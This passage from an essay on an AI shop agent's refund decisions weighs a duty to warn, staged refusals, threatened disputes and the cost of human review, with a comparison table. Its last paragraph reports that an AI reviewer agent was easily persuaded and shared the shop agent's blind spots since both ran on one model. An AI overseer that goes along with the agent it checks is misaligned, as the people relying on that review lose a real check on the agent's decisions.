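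The duty makes more sense for steps that take almost no effort. The shop could email customers a few days before the deadline. If the man mentions using the grinder with a frayed cord, the agent should immediately tell him to stop, whether or not it pays him.

A staged response starts with a polite refusal that cites the policy. If the customer then gives a reason that could change the answer, the agent checks it or asks a person to decide. The agent pays once the evidence shows the customer is right. A threat to post a bad review doesn't move the case to the next stage, because it doesn't affect whether the shop owes him money.

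| What the customer says | No-duty rule | Corrective precaution | Staged response |
|---|---|---|---|
| He forgot the deadline | Refuse | Pay, if both sides' losses count equally | Refuse and explain |
| The grinder arrived late | Believe him, unless there is reason for doubt | Check, because checking is cheap | Check, and pay if he is right |
| He is using it with a frayed cord | Warn him, now that the danger is known | Warn him | Warn him at once |

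A customer who makes it certain that he will dispute the charge is harder to deal with. Refusing him costs the shop $60 and paying him costs only $40, so he has given it a reason to yield, as the pedestrian does when she steps out 150 feet ahead of the car. But the shop can still refuse, because if paying him leads even one more person to make the same threat and get $40, it spends $80 instead of $60. The shop can afford to lose an extra $20 on this customer to protect its policy, but a car can't hit a pedestrian to protect its right of way.

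Asking a person to decide also costs money. Suppose each review costs $5 and one late customer in ten is owed a refund. Reviewing all ten cases would cost $50 to correct a single $40 mistake. If the agent first asks each customer for proof of the delivery date and only three reply, the reviews cost $15. The reviewer also has to be harder to persuade than the agent. Anthropic's chief executive agent wasn't, and the company noted that this agent shared many of the shop agent's blind spots because both ran on the same model.
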